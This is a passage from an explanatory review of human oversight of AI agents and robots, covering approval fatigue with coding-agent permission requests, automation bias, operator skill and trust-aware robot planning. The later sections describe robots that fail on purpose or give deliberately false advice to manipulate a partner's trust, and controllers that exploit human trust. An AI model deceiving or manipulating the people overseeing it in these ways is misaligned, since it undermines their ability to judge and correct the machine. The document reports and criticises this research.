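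The requests may also give people too little information. An operator can understand the words of a command without knowing what it will do, and one interviewee approved an action only for the agent to do something unexpected. In the survey, 63 per cent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Many agents display their reasoning, but more explanation informs only people who have time to read it, and 42 per cent of respondents sometimes skipped or cut short their review because of time, fatigue or the amount of text.

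About 77 per cent of respondents said that they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent said that they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention if dangerous requests look dangerous, but it gives little protection against a dangerous command that resembles the routine ones before it.

These findings are all self-reported, and the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and online communities. The answers are also not fully consistent, since 70 per cent claimed to pay close attention to permissions but fewer than half claimed to read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so software should not treat it as proof of what the user wants.

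### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

If approval fatigue were the whole story, people should become steadily more passive as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study published in February, found something less simple. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the point where the agent stops.)

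Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for moments when they need to intervene. This is consistent with a survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 69 per cent of practitioners said that they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works.

The rise in interruptions may have other causes. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while one who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt it. The same objection may count as a refusal for a newcomer and an interruption for an experienced user. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users may approve actions one by one only because that is the software's default.

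People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching its mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Claude, the model that runs the agent, sorted the interruptions into these groups because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

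The figures on approval and interruption by experience cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day and had evidently kept using the product. These users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The figures also come from one company's product, used overwhelmingly for programming, where people can test the result before they release it. The study doesn't count the harmful actions that users failed to stop, so it can show that experienced users supervise differently from new ones, but not whether they supervise better or worse.

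### What a high approval rate can show

If almost every request is safe, a careful operator should approve almost every request. Suppose 50 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. An inattentive operator refuses seven of the dangerous ones, along with 293 harmless ones because they would prefer a different approach, and so approves 97 per cent of requests. A vigilant operator refuses the same 293 harmless requests and all 50 dangerous ones, and so approves 96.6 per cent. The vigilant operator stops about seven times as many dangerous actions, but the approval rates differ by less than half a percentage point.

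Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people are willing to say no. But it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan is a draft of a whole piece of work and may give them many more reasons to object, most of them unrelated to danger.

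The approval rate also leaves out requests that never appear. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. People who turn requests off because they are tired of them no longer count towards the approval rate.

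A user who misses dangerous requests is not necessarily complacent, because reading every request properly may not be worth the time. If one request in 2,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, the user spends about 11 hours reading for every dangerous request, or 22 hours for every one they catch if careful reading exposes only half of them. That time is well spent if the agent could delete a company's customer records, but not if it works on a copy of a project that the user could restore in minutes.

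To find out whether people over-rely on machines, researchers need to know what share of bad requests people refuse. Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in a specially prepared environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the request.

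This is much stronger evidence of over-reliance than the 97 per cent approval rate, because the right answer was clear in every case. Still, the testers paid some attention. If they refused about 3 per cent of ordinary requests, as real users do, they were more than four times as likely to refuse a dangerous one. That gives a *d′* of about 0.8, where zero means guessing, well below the novice's 1.4 in the earlier example.

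About 17 per cent of testers refused a dangerous command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

The testers also had less to lose than a programmer at work, because the code was not theirs and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. Real users might therefore refuse more often. On the other hand, a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than most of the harmful actions an agent might propose in a real project.

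Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company also found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. People chose which method to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Neither result shows that the check is better than a person who reads every request, and Anthropic conceded in its earlier article that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for such a person.

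People refused far more bad requests in an experiment without programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action refused about 60 per cent of the unnecessary actions and about 6 per cent of the necessary ones, a *d′* of about 1.8.

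Several differences could explain why these people did better than the testers. The agent exceeded its task in more than a third of its requests, so a check was likely to find something. The requests described each action in plain language, which made them easy to check, and participants had no programming to do at the same time. The attention account predicts that each of these would help. But the two experiments also differed in their participants and in what counted as a bad request, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

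Fatigue cannot be the only reason why people approved so many of the seven excessive actions. Another group of Yan's participants saw only ten requests each, because a model had already let through eight harmless ones. They still approved 46 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 40 per cent among people who saw all 18 requests. Even 18 is few compared with the number in a programmer's working day, so these results are weak evidence about what happens after hundreds.

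Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as excessive if the assigned task did not call for it, even if the participant would have welcomed it. Of the people who decided on each action individually, 88 per cent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might want. Only 21 per cent let it announce publicly that they were travelling. About 35 per cent let it read their private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The phone call accounts for nearly a third of the excessive actions this group approved. They approved about 32 per cent of the other excessive actions.

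## How results differ with the operator's skill

An average refusal rate is a poor guide to any one operator, because operators differ in three skills. *Task skill* is how well the operator would do the job alone. *Machine skill* is knowing how to direct the machine and when it tends to fail. *Self-assessment* is how accurately the operator judges their own ability. An experienced surgeon may have high task skill but not know when a new diagnostic program tends to fail, while a student who has used such programs for years may know this but have little task skill. Either may misjudge their own ability.

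Suppose a machine gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, a novice gets 60 and an expert gets 90. If their errors are independent of the machine's, the cases divide as follows:

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Person and machine both right | 48 | 72 |
| Only the machine right | 32 | 8 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 2 |

The operator's skill at the task limits how many right answers the machine can add, to 32 for the novice and eight for the expert. The expert also has more to lose, since always following the machine would mean giving up 18 right answers.

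Operators who are skilled at working with the machine get more of the possible gain, because they can better tell when the machine is likely to be right in a disagreement. A novice who picks the right side in 70 per cent of disagreements gets about 79 cases right, and one who does so in 90 per cent gets about 88.

Self-assessment matters most when the operator can't tell the cases apart. A novice who knows the machine is better follows it every time and gets 80 right, while one who thinks they are as good as the expert keeps their own answers and stays at 60.

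### When to help the robot, and where to send it

In the tunnel-robot experiment, Jiang and colleagues compared 11 novices, 11 intermediates and five experienced operators. The intermediates knew something about AI and robotics but were new to this simulator, while the experienced operators had used it for one to five years. The experienced group therefore probably had more machine skill and more task skill, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

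Novices stepped in earlier than the other two groups, who tended to wait until the robot had met an obstacle and was close to the planned failure. The novices' comments suggest that they reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. The other groups more often gave the robot time to recover on its own.

Most people in every group placed their waypoint close to the robot, but the groups differed in the direction they chose. Experienced operators pointed the robot away from the trouble spot. Novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way, which led to detours, and in one tunnel they sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. The intermediates thus resembled the experienced operators in their timing and the novices in their directions, which suggests that knowing when a robot needs help is a different ability from knowing what help to give.

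The simulation stopped as soon as a participant placed a waypoint, so the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered. It covered more after help from experienced or intermediate operators than after help from novices or with no help. Novices' help made no significant difference, and some of it made matters worse. In the tunnel where the planned failure was a bad choice at a junction, the robot did better on its own than with human help. That mistake came near the end of the mission, and most participants had presumably either used their one waypoint by then or missed the problem.

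Five people are too few to establish how experienced operators behave in general, since one unusual person makes up a fifth of the group. The published significance levels also look too strong, because the analysis appears to treat the 108 trials as independent, although each person contributed four and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. For ground covered, the overall difference between groups was only modestly significant (*p* = 0.036), which is hard to reconcile with the reported differences between particular groups at *p* < 0.001. The difference in timing is more believable, partly because participants' explanations fit it, but the choice of tunnel affected timing more than expertise did.

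Intermediates were the least confident in their interventions. On a ten-point scale, they rated their confidence at 4.2 on average, compared with 7.0 for novices and 6.8 for experienced operators. Jiang and colleagues suggest that intermediates were more aware of their limitations. Only 19 of the 27 people answered, but if the pattern is real, a robot that gave more control to confident operators would give more to novices than to intermediates, even though intermediates helped it more.

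Most participants wanted the robot to ask when it needed help. The researchers describe this preference as particularly strong among novices, though the difference between groups was not significant. Such requests would help with the novices' poor timing, but would do little for an operator who then sends the robot in the wrong direction.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Experience can also protect people from a machine's mistakes. The mammogram experiment described earlier comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The readers had three levels of experience, and they placed each mammogram in one of the standard categories that doctors use to report how suspicious it looks. The percentages of mammograms that readers rated correctly were:

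| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least and most experienced readers differed by less than three percentage points when the machine's suggestions were right, but by about 26 points when the suggestions were wrong. Checking the readers' work only on cases with correct suggestions would therefore have hidden most of the difference in skill. Moderate experience gave little protection against wrong suggestions.

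The direction of the errors suggests that the machine was partly responsible for them. When it proposed too high a category, it pulled inexperienced readers further towards that category (average bias score 4.0) than very experienced ones (1.2). Some of these cases may also have been hard, which the experiment cannot rule out because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery), once with an AI system and once without. In some scans, the system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the system, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced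 readers stayed at 19.

Without the system, all three groups did about equally well on these scans. The very experienced readers were better at resisting a false finding, which a test of unaided accuracy on the same scans would not have revealed. But with nine readers in three groups, the result may depend a lot on who happened to take part.

### Experience as a predictor of who benefits

A much larger experiment with chest X-rays gives little support for using radiologists' experience to decide who should get AI assistance. In it, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities such as fluid around the lungs, seeing an AI system's estimates for some patients but not for others. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

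The effect of assistance varied widely among radiologists. It reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3, while unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The researchers tried to predict who would benefit from whether each radiologist had more than six years' experience, specialised in the chest, and had used AI tools before. The half predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the other half by 0.09.

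Radiologists did differ in how much they benefited. When the researchers divided them by their actual benefit and allowed for chance variation, the upper half improved by 0.47 points and the lower half got worse by 0.36. Years of experience and the other two facts poorly predicted which half a radiologist would be in. A weak relationship may still exist, because the estimates for the predicted groups were uncertain by about 0.3 points either way.

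Unaided accuracy was no better at predicting how much radiologists benefited from the aid. When the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same patients, a strong but false relationship appeared because of *regression to the mean*. Suppose all radiologists are equally skilled and would average 80 per cent over many cases. On a short test, some will score 70 and others 90 by luck. If they repeat the test with a useless aid, both groups will score about 80, and the aid will seem to have raised the low scorers by ten points and lowered the high scorers by ten. The researchers avoided this error by measuring skill on one set of patients and benefit on another.

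The accuracy of the AI system's estimates had a clearer effect. When an estimate was within 20 points of the reference, assistance reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, assistance increased their error by about 17 points. The system made errors this large in only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 readings in the most accurate range.

This may explain why experience mattered in the mammogram experiment but not here. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong on purpose, so resistance to bad advice had a large effect on the results. If a real system is seldom badly wrong, the same resistance will hardly change a radiologist's average performance, though it could still matter a great deal to the few patients the system is badly wrong about.

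### Knowing about AI

Many organisations teach staff how AI works, hoping they will rely on it more sensibly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

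Horowitz and Kahn also gave each person a score for "AI background", which combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance rose to 25 per cent at moderate scores and fell to 16 per cent at the highest. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

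The curve shows how reliance changes with knowledge, but not whether people get better at judging when to rely on advice. A change of answer counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so the fall in reliance among the most knowledgeable people could mean that they recognise bad advice, or only that they take less advice of any kind. There are also few people at the top of the curve, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

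Task skill was also very low. With no time limit and immediate feedback, people got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5. They could tell roughly from the feedback how good they were, but they made little use of it. Each extra correct answer in practice lowered the chance of changing an answer after the algorithm's advice by only about one percentage point.

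Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. The advice was wrong in only about half the trials, so cadets switched in roughly 8 per cent of the trials with wrong advice and the comparison group in roughly 18 per cent.

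The cadets were much better at the task, with 77 per cent of their practice answers correct compared with 52 per cent, and they knew more about AI. Neither difference seems to explain the result. When Kahn and colleagues adjusted for both, cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice, and AI background did not predict who would. (This analysis looked for a steady trend, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall.)

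The researchers think military education may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The two groups also differed in nationality and probably in motivation, since cadets expect to make such decisions for real. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a language model, while the cadets took it in 2025.

Cadets also responded more to what the researchers told them about the adviser's testing. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told testing was still under way. Among the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Responding to such information is sensible, though in this experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

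Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials, and infer that whatever protected the cadets did not make them more willing to accept good advice. This inference is doubtful because correct advice came in only about half of the trials, so the figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. Given the number of trials, the count seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

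### When a team beats both of its members

A team shows *complementarity* when it does better than either the person or the machine would alone. Schemmer and colleagues made this their test of appropriate reliance. In the example at the start of this section, the novice's team has to get more than 80 cases right to pass this test, and the expert's team has to get more than 90.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with a machine did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the machine. Teams tended to beat both when people were better than the machine, but to do worse than the machine when it was better. Teams also did worse on decisions than on creating content, such as text or images, though far fewer experiments had tested content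 creation.

People's habit of sticking to their own answers could produce this pattern. Suppose the novice and the expert in the example each keep their own answer in 70 per cent of disagreements, chosen at random. The novice gets 66 cases right, six more than alone but 14 fewer than the machine. The expert gets 87, only three fewer than alone. The expert would therefore need only a modest ability to recognise the machine's good advice to do better than alone, while the novice would need a much greater ability to beat the machine. People who are better at a task are probably also better at recognising good advice about it, which would widen the difference.

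The experiments in this meta-analysis date from before mid-2023. Machines have since improved at many of the tasks, so there may now be more cases in which the machine does better alone than with a person who can overrule it. An organisation may still have reason to keep the person, who may have information that the machine lacks or may be there to catch rare and serious failures.

A team does not always perform better when the human and the machine both have useful information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but background information about the patient, which the AI system did not have, did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, a mistake that can also mislead an operator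 who hears an alarm. Their study appears to draw on the same chest X-ray experiment, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence.

Radiologists gave a machine's predictions too little weight in the study by Agarwal and colleagues and too much in the mammogram experiment, but these findings can both be true. A radiologist may underuse good predictions for most patients and still make serious errors on the few whose predictions are badly wrong, as the 17-point rise in error suggests. Advice to trust the machine more would then reduce the first problem and worsen the second, and advice to trust it less would do the reverse.

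### Domain knowledge and coding agents

With a coding agent, the operator sets the goal and judges the result, while the machine does most of the work in between. This raises the question of whether operators still need to know how to program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do and 20 per cent of those on how to do it.

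Claude rated each user's expertise from the session transcript, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked it to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating was for expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who had never programmed in Python but knew exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts had to follow could count as an expert.

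A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15 per cent of sessions and users rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33 per cent, so most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of other users.

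Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they are used to giving instructions, or because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. Anthropic concludes that understanding the problem matters more than a background in coding.

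That may be right, but the expertise rating and the measure of success both came from the same transcripts. A user whose session goes smoothly has fewer chances to be corrected, and so may look more expert. Experts may also ask for more tests and save their work more often, which leaves more evidence of success even when the work is no better. By the looser standard of at least partial success, novices succeeded 77 per cent of the time and the others 91 or 92 per cent. That difference is clear, but much smaller than the doubling in verified success.

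Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group. This reduces the risk that differences in results came from experts choosing easier tasks. The comparison doesn't separate knowledge of the problem from skill at directing Claude, because precise directions and well-chosen checks are signs of both. Occupation is also not a direct measure of coding experience. Claude inferred it from clues in about 70 per cent of sessions, and a scientist or financial analyst may have programmed for years. The study therefore supports the claim that people outside software jobs can succeed with a coding agent more strongly than the claim that programming experience doesn't help them.

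### Do machines equalise skill?

People often claim that AI assistance helps the least skilled most and so narrows the gap between them and experts. Some evidence supports this. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees gained more than experts from a polyp-spotting aid, and the least experienced workers gained most in a well-known call-centre study. This may happen because, as in the example with the novice and the expert, a good machine can correct more mistakes for someone who makes more of them.

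The gap is harder to close when the operator has to contribute something that the machine lacks. The tunnel robot needed someone to recognise a problem and point the robot the right way, and novices on average helped little. Claude Code needed a clear goal and someone to check the result. But neither study shows that the machine widened the gap. Anthropic did not compare Claude's users with people working without it, and a novice who succeeds in 15 per cent of sessions might otherwise have built nothing.

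Less skilled operators may lose the most accuracy when a machine is wrong. Suppose that without a machine's suggestions, inexperienced mammogram readers would get 55 per cent of cases right and very experienced ones 75 per cent. Suppose also that with suggestions, both groups do as well as Dratsch and colleagues found. If the machine is right in 95 per cent of cases, the inexperienced readers get 76.7 per cent right overall and the very experienced ones 80.5 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about four. But in the 5 per cent of cases where the machine is wrong, the gap is 26 points, and the inexperienced readers do far worse than they would have done alone.

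If the same machine were right in only 70 per cent of cases, the inexperienced readers would get about 62 per cent right, a gain of nearly seven points, and the very experienced ones about 71 per cent, a loss of nearly four. With equal numbers in each group, average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points, which would hide the loss among the very experienced readers. The gap between the groups would roughly halve, but more than a third of that narrowing would come from the very experienced readers getting worse.

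## How a machine can estimate its partner's trust and skill

Years of experience, specialty and earlier test scores poorly predicted which radiologists an AI system would help. A machine that works with the same person for a while can also use that person's actions as evidence. For example, if an operator keeps stopping a robot before it picks up anything fragile, the interruptions help indicate how much the operator trusts it. The machine can use this evidence in a POMDP, a model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden.

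A POMDP has six main parts. *States* are the possible situations, such as a tunnel being open or blocked. *Actions* are what the machine can do, and *observations* are what it can sense afterwards. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in one state leads to another state. *Observation probabilities* give the chance of each observation in each state, and *rewards* score the results. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value.

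Since the machine can't see the true state, it keeps a belief, a probability for each state. After taking action *a* and making observation *o*, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in state *s′* = η × P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × old belief in *s*

The sum over all earlier states *s* gives the predicted probability of each new state *s′* after the action. Multiplying by P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) gives more weight to the states that fit the observation, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving a POMDP means finding a rule that gives, for every possible belief, the action with the highest expected total reward.

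A designer can add the partner's trust to the hidden state. Suppose a robot clearing a table estimates a 60 per cent chance that its partner's trust is high. It carries off a plastic bottle safely. Such a success turns low trust into high trust a quarter of the time, so the chance that trust is high rises to 70 per cent. The robot then reaches for a glass. A partner with high trust would stop it 10 per cent of the time, and one with low trust would stop it 60 per cent of the time. If the partner stops it, the chance that trust is high falls to 28 per cent (0.07 ÷ 0.25). If the partner lets it carry on, the chance rises to 84 per cent.

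### Bottles before the wine glass

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built a robot that plans this way. It had to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it moved towards an object, its partner could let it try or step in and move the object by hand. Stepping in scored nothing; otherwise the score depended on the object and whether the robot dropped it.

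The researchers fitted their model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. When people stepped in, it stayed level or dipped slightly. The model gives the chance that a person lets the robot try as

1 / (1 + e^(−*v*)), where *v* = *b* × score for success + (1 − *b*) × score for failure

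Here *b*, which depends on the person's trust, is their estimate of the robot's chance of success. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to a doubtful person and a confident one.

| | Success | Failure | Lets it try if *b* is 60% | Lets it try if *b* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 65% | 71% |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 40% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 14% | 86% |

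Dropping a bottle does no harm, so people let the robot try whether they trust it or not. The robot can therefore build trust by handling bottles, with little risk that people will interrupt it. Whether they let it handle the glass depends strongly on their trust, so that decision is much better evidence of how much they trust it.

Chen and colleagues compared this robot with a *myopic* one, which ignored trust and went for the highest score first, starting with the glass. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. Both robots always succeeded, but the trust-aware robot's teams scored higher among 201 people online (*p* = 0.006) and among 20 who worked with a real robot arm (*p* = 0.004). With the real arm, people stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass when the robot was trust-aware, and never for the can. The robot had no access to anyone's trust ratings.

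Because the robot never failed in these experiments, every intervention was a mistake, and any method that discouraged people from stepping in would have looked good. A robot that always moved the bottles first might have done as well without estimating anything. The experiments give stronger evidence for moving the bottles first than for estimating each person's trust. Including trust improved predictions of what people did only a little, and some improvement was to be expected because the model with trust had more free parameters.

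### Acting to change the partner's trust

The trust-aware robot carries bottles partly to influence its partner. The same calculation can lead it to take stranger actions. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that dropped the glass nine times in ten, so its partner should step in. Letting the robot lift the glass loses 7.8 points on average. The researchers also reduced the score for each bottle to 0.3 and let the robot fail on purpose.

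The best plan was then to try the can first and see what the partner did. If she stepped in, her trust was probably already low, and the robot went on to the glass. If she let the robot try, her trust was probably high. The robot then failed with the bottles on purpose to make her more likely to stop it when it reached for the glass. Failing with three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance that she steps in by more than about 12 percentage points. At the original score of one point per bottle, the increase would have to be more than 38 percentage points.

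In the simulation, this robot averaged −1.33 points, compared with −1.67 for one that tried to keep trust as high as possible. The difference is small, and no person in these experiments worked with a robot that failed on purpose. The robot's plan to deceive its partner followed from a model in which the robot's actions affect trust and trust affects the score, not from an instruction to deceive.

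A robot could instead warn its partner that it will probably drop the glass. The arm that Chen and colleagues used could not speak, but they doubt that a warning is always enough. They point out that Tesla tells its customers to keep their hands on the wheel, but drivers may ignore this after thousands of trouble-free miles. This is a good reason not to rely on warnings alone, but deliberate failure has drawbacks that the model leaves out. The model treats trust as a single number for all objects, so it can't represent that the partner now trusts the robot too little with the bottles and may step in needlessly next time. And if she found out that the robot sometimes fails on purpose, she could no longer judge its abilities from its failures.

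Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found another way a robot can come to manipulate its partner. They simulated a person and a robot searching a town for threats. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear, which takes extra time but prevents injury. The person's trust follows the Beta model, which keeps a running count of successes and failures. They compared two models of how a person who doesn't trust the robot behaves. In the *disuse* model the person ignores the robot's advice and decides alone, and in the *reverse psychology* model the person does the opposite of what the robot advises.

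In the reverse psychology model, a person whose trust is 0.2 follows the advice 20 per cent of the time and does the opposite 80 per cent of the time. A robot that detects a threat can then get the person to wear the gear more often by advising against it. This bad advice lowers trust further, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite. A robot that planned only for the mission behaved this way. Guo, Shi and Yang corrected this by adding a bonus for actions that raise trust, which starts large and shrinks as the mission goes on. They report that the team's performance did not suffer significantly.

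The paper cites evidence of reverse psychology between people, but its simulation does not test whether people respond to robots this way. If they don't, giving false advice to someone who distrusts the robot is dangerous. Suppose the person ignores advice they distrust and would wear the gear 70 per cent of the time on their own judgement. At a trust of 0.2, they would wear it 76 per cent of the time after honest advice and 56 per cent after false advice, while the robot's model predicts 80 per cent after false advice.

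In these examples the robot and the person want the same result. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) reports that misleading actions emerge naturally when a robot plans its actions assuming that the person trusts it, and that a robot with a different objective from the person's can exploit that trust. Drivers competing for space on a road have different objectives. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, studied a car that repeatedly merges into a lane in front of the same driver. If the car always gives way, the driver may learn to stop letting it in. Earlier controllers prevented this by making the car unpredictable, which made people trust it less.

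The controller that Mun and colleagues designed estimates where the driver would place the car on a scale from assertive (0) to defensive (1). It also estimates something that changes faster, how much weight the driver is giving to progress and to safety at that moment. It then chooses manoeuvres that limit

β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

The influence cost rises when the driver sees the car as easy to influence, and the trust cost rises when the car behaves erratically. A designer sets β between 0 and 1. In tests that included a study with human drivers, the controller did about as well at the task as unpredictable controllers, and people trusted it significantly more. But the tests count it as a success when the driver gives way, which may not be what the driver wanted.

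A useful test of such behaviour is whether it leaves the person with a more accurate view of the machine. A robot that starts by carrying bottles passes, because it really can carry them. A car that merges firmly also passes if it will keep doing so. Deliberate failures and deliberately bad advice do not pass, even when they lead the person to the right decision.

### Learning how good an adviser is

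A machine may also need to know how far it should trust the person. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) consider a robot that receives suggestions from an adviser of unknown quality. The adviser and the robot want the same result but have different information. The chance that the adviser suggests an action is

P(suggestion) ∝ exp(λ × value of the suggested action)

where λ measures how good the adviser is. Suppose three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3. An adviser with λ = 0 picks at random, so each has a probability of one third. With λ = 1 the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and with λ = 5 the adviser almost always suggests the best action.

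The robot treats λ as part of the hidden state and revises its belief after each suggestion. Suppose it starts out thinking that the adviser is equally likely to be random or to have λ = 1. If the adviser suggests the worst action, the probability that the adviser is random rises to 0.333 ÷ (0.333 + 0.090), or about 79 per cent. If the adviser suggests the best action instead, that probability falls to about 33 per cent.

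That calculation assumes the robot knows what each action is worth, which it usually doesn't. An odd suggestion may therefore mean either that the adviser is poor or that the adviser has seen something the robot has missed. Suppose a target is either north or south of a robot, and the robot is 80 per cent sure it is south. The robot's adviser is equally likely to be guessing at random or to be right 90 per cent of the time. If the adviser says north, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the adviser is guessing from 50 to 66 per cent, and the probability that the target is north from 20 to 37 per cent.

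Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method in *Tag*, a standard simulation in which a robot chases a target that it usually can't see. The robot received a suggestion at every step. The table gives the average score per chase, where closer to zero is better.

| | Adviser with λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Always obeys | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Assumes that λ = 5 | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 |
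| Learns the adviser's reliability | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

With the poor adviser, a robot that obeyed every suggestion did worse than one that received no advice. A robot that learned the adviser's reliability did better than both, and as well as one that was given λ from the start. Bad advice can still be useful to a machine that can estimate how reliable it is, just as an unreliable alarm can be useful to an operator who knows how unreliable it is.

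No people took part in these tests. The adviser was a program that chose its suggestions by the same formula the robot used to interpret them, which real people are unlikely to match. The researchers also tried an adviser that didn't follow the formula, a simulated sensor that gave a direction only when the target was near certain walls. The robot scored about −7.4 when it could ask the sensor for advice, so the method doesn't depend entirely on the formula being right. But the sensor never misled the robot in the way a confident and mistaken person can.

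### When to ask for help

Advice at every step would wear out a human adviser, so a machine needs to decide when to ask. Asking is worthwhile when

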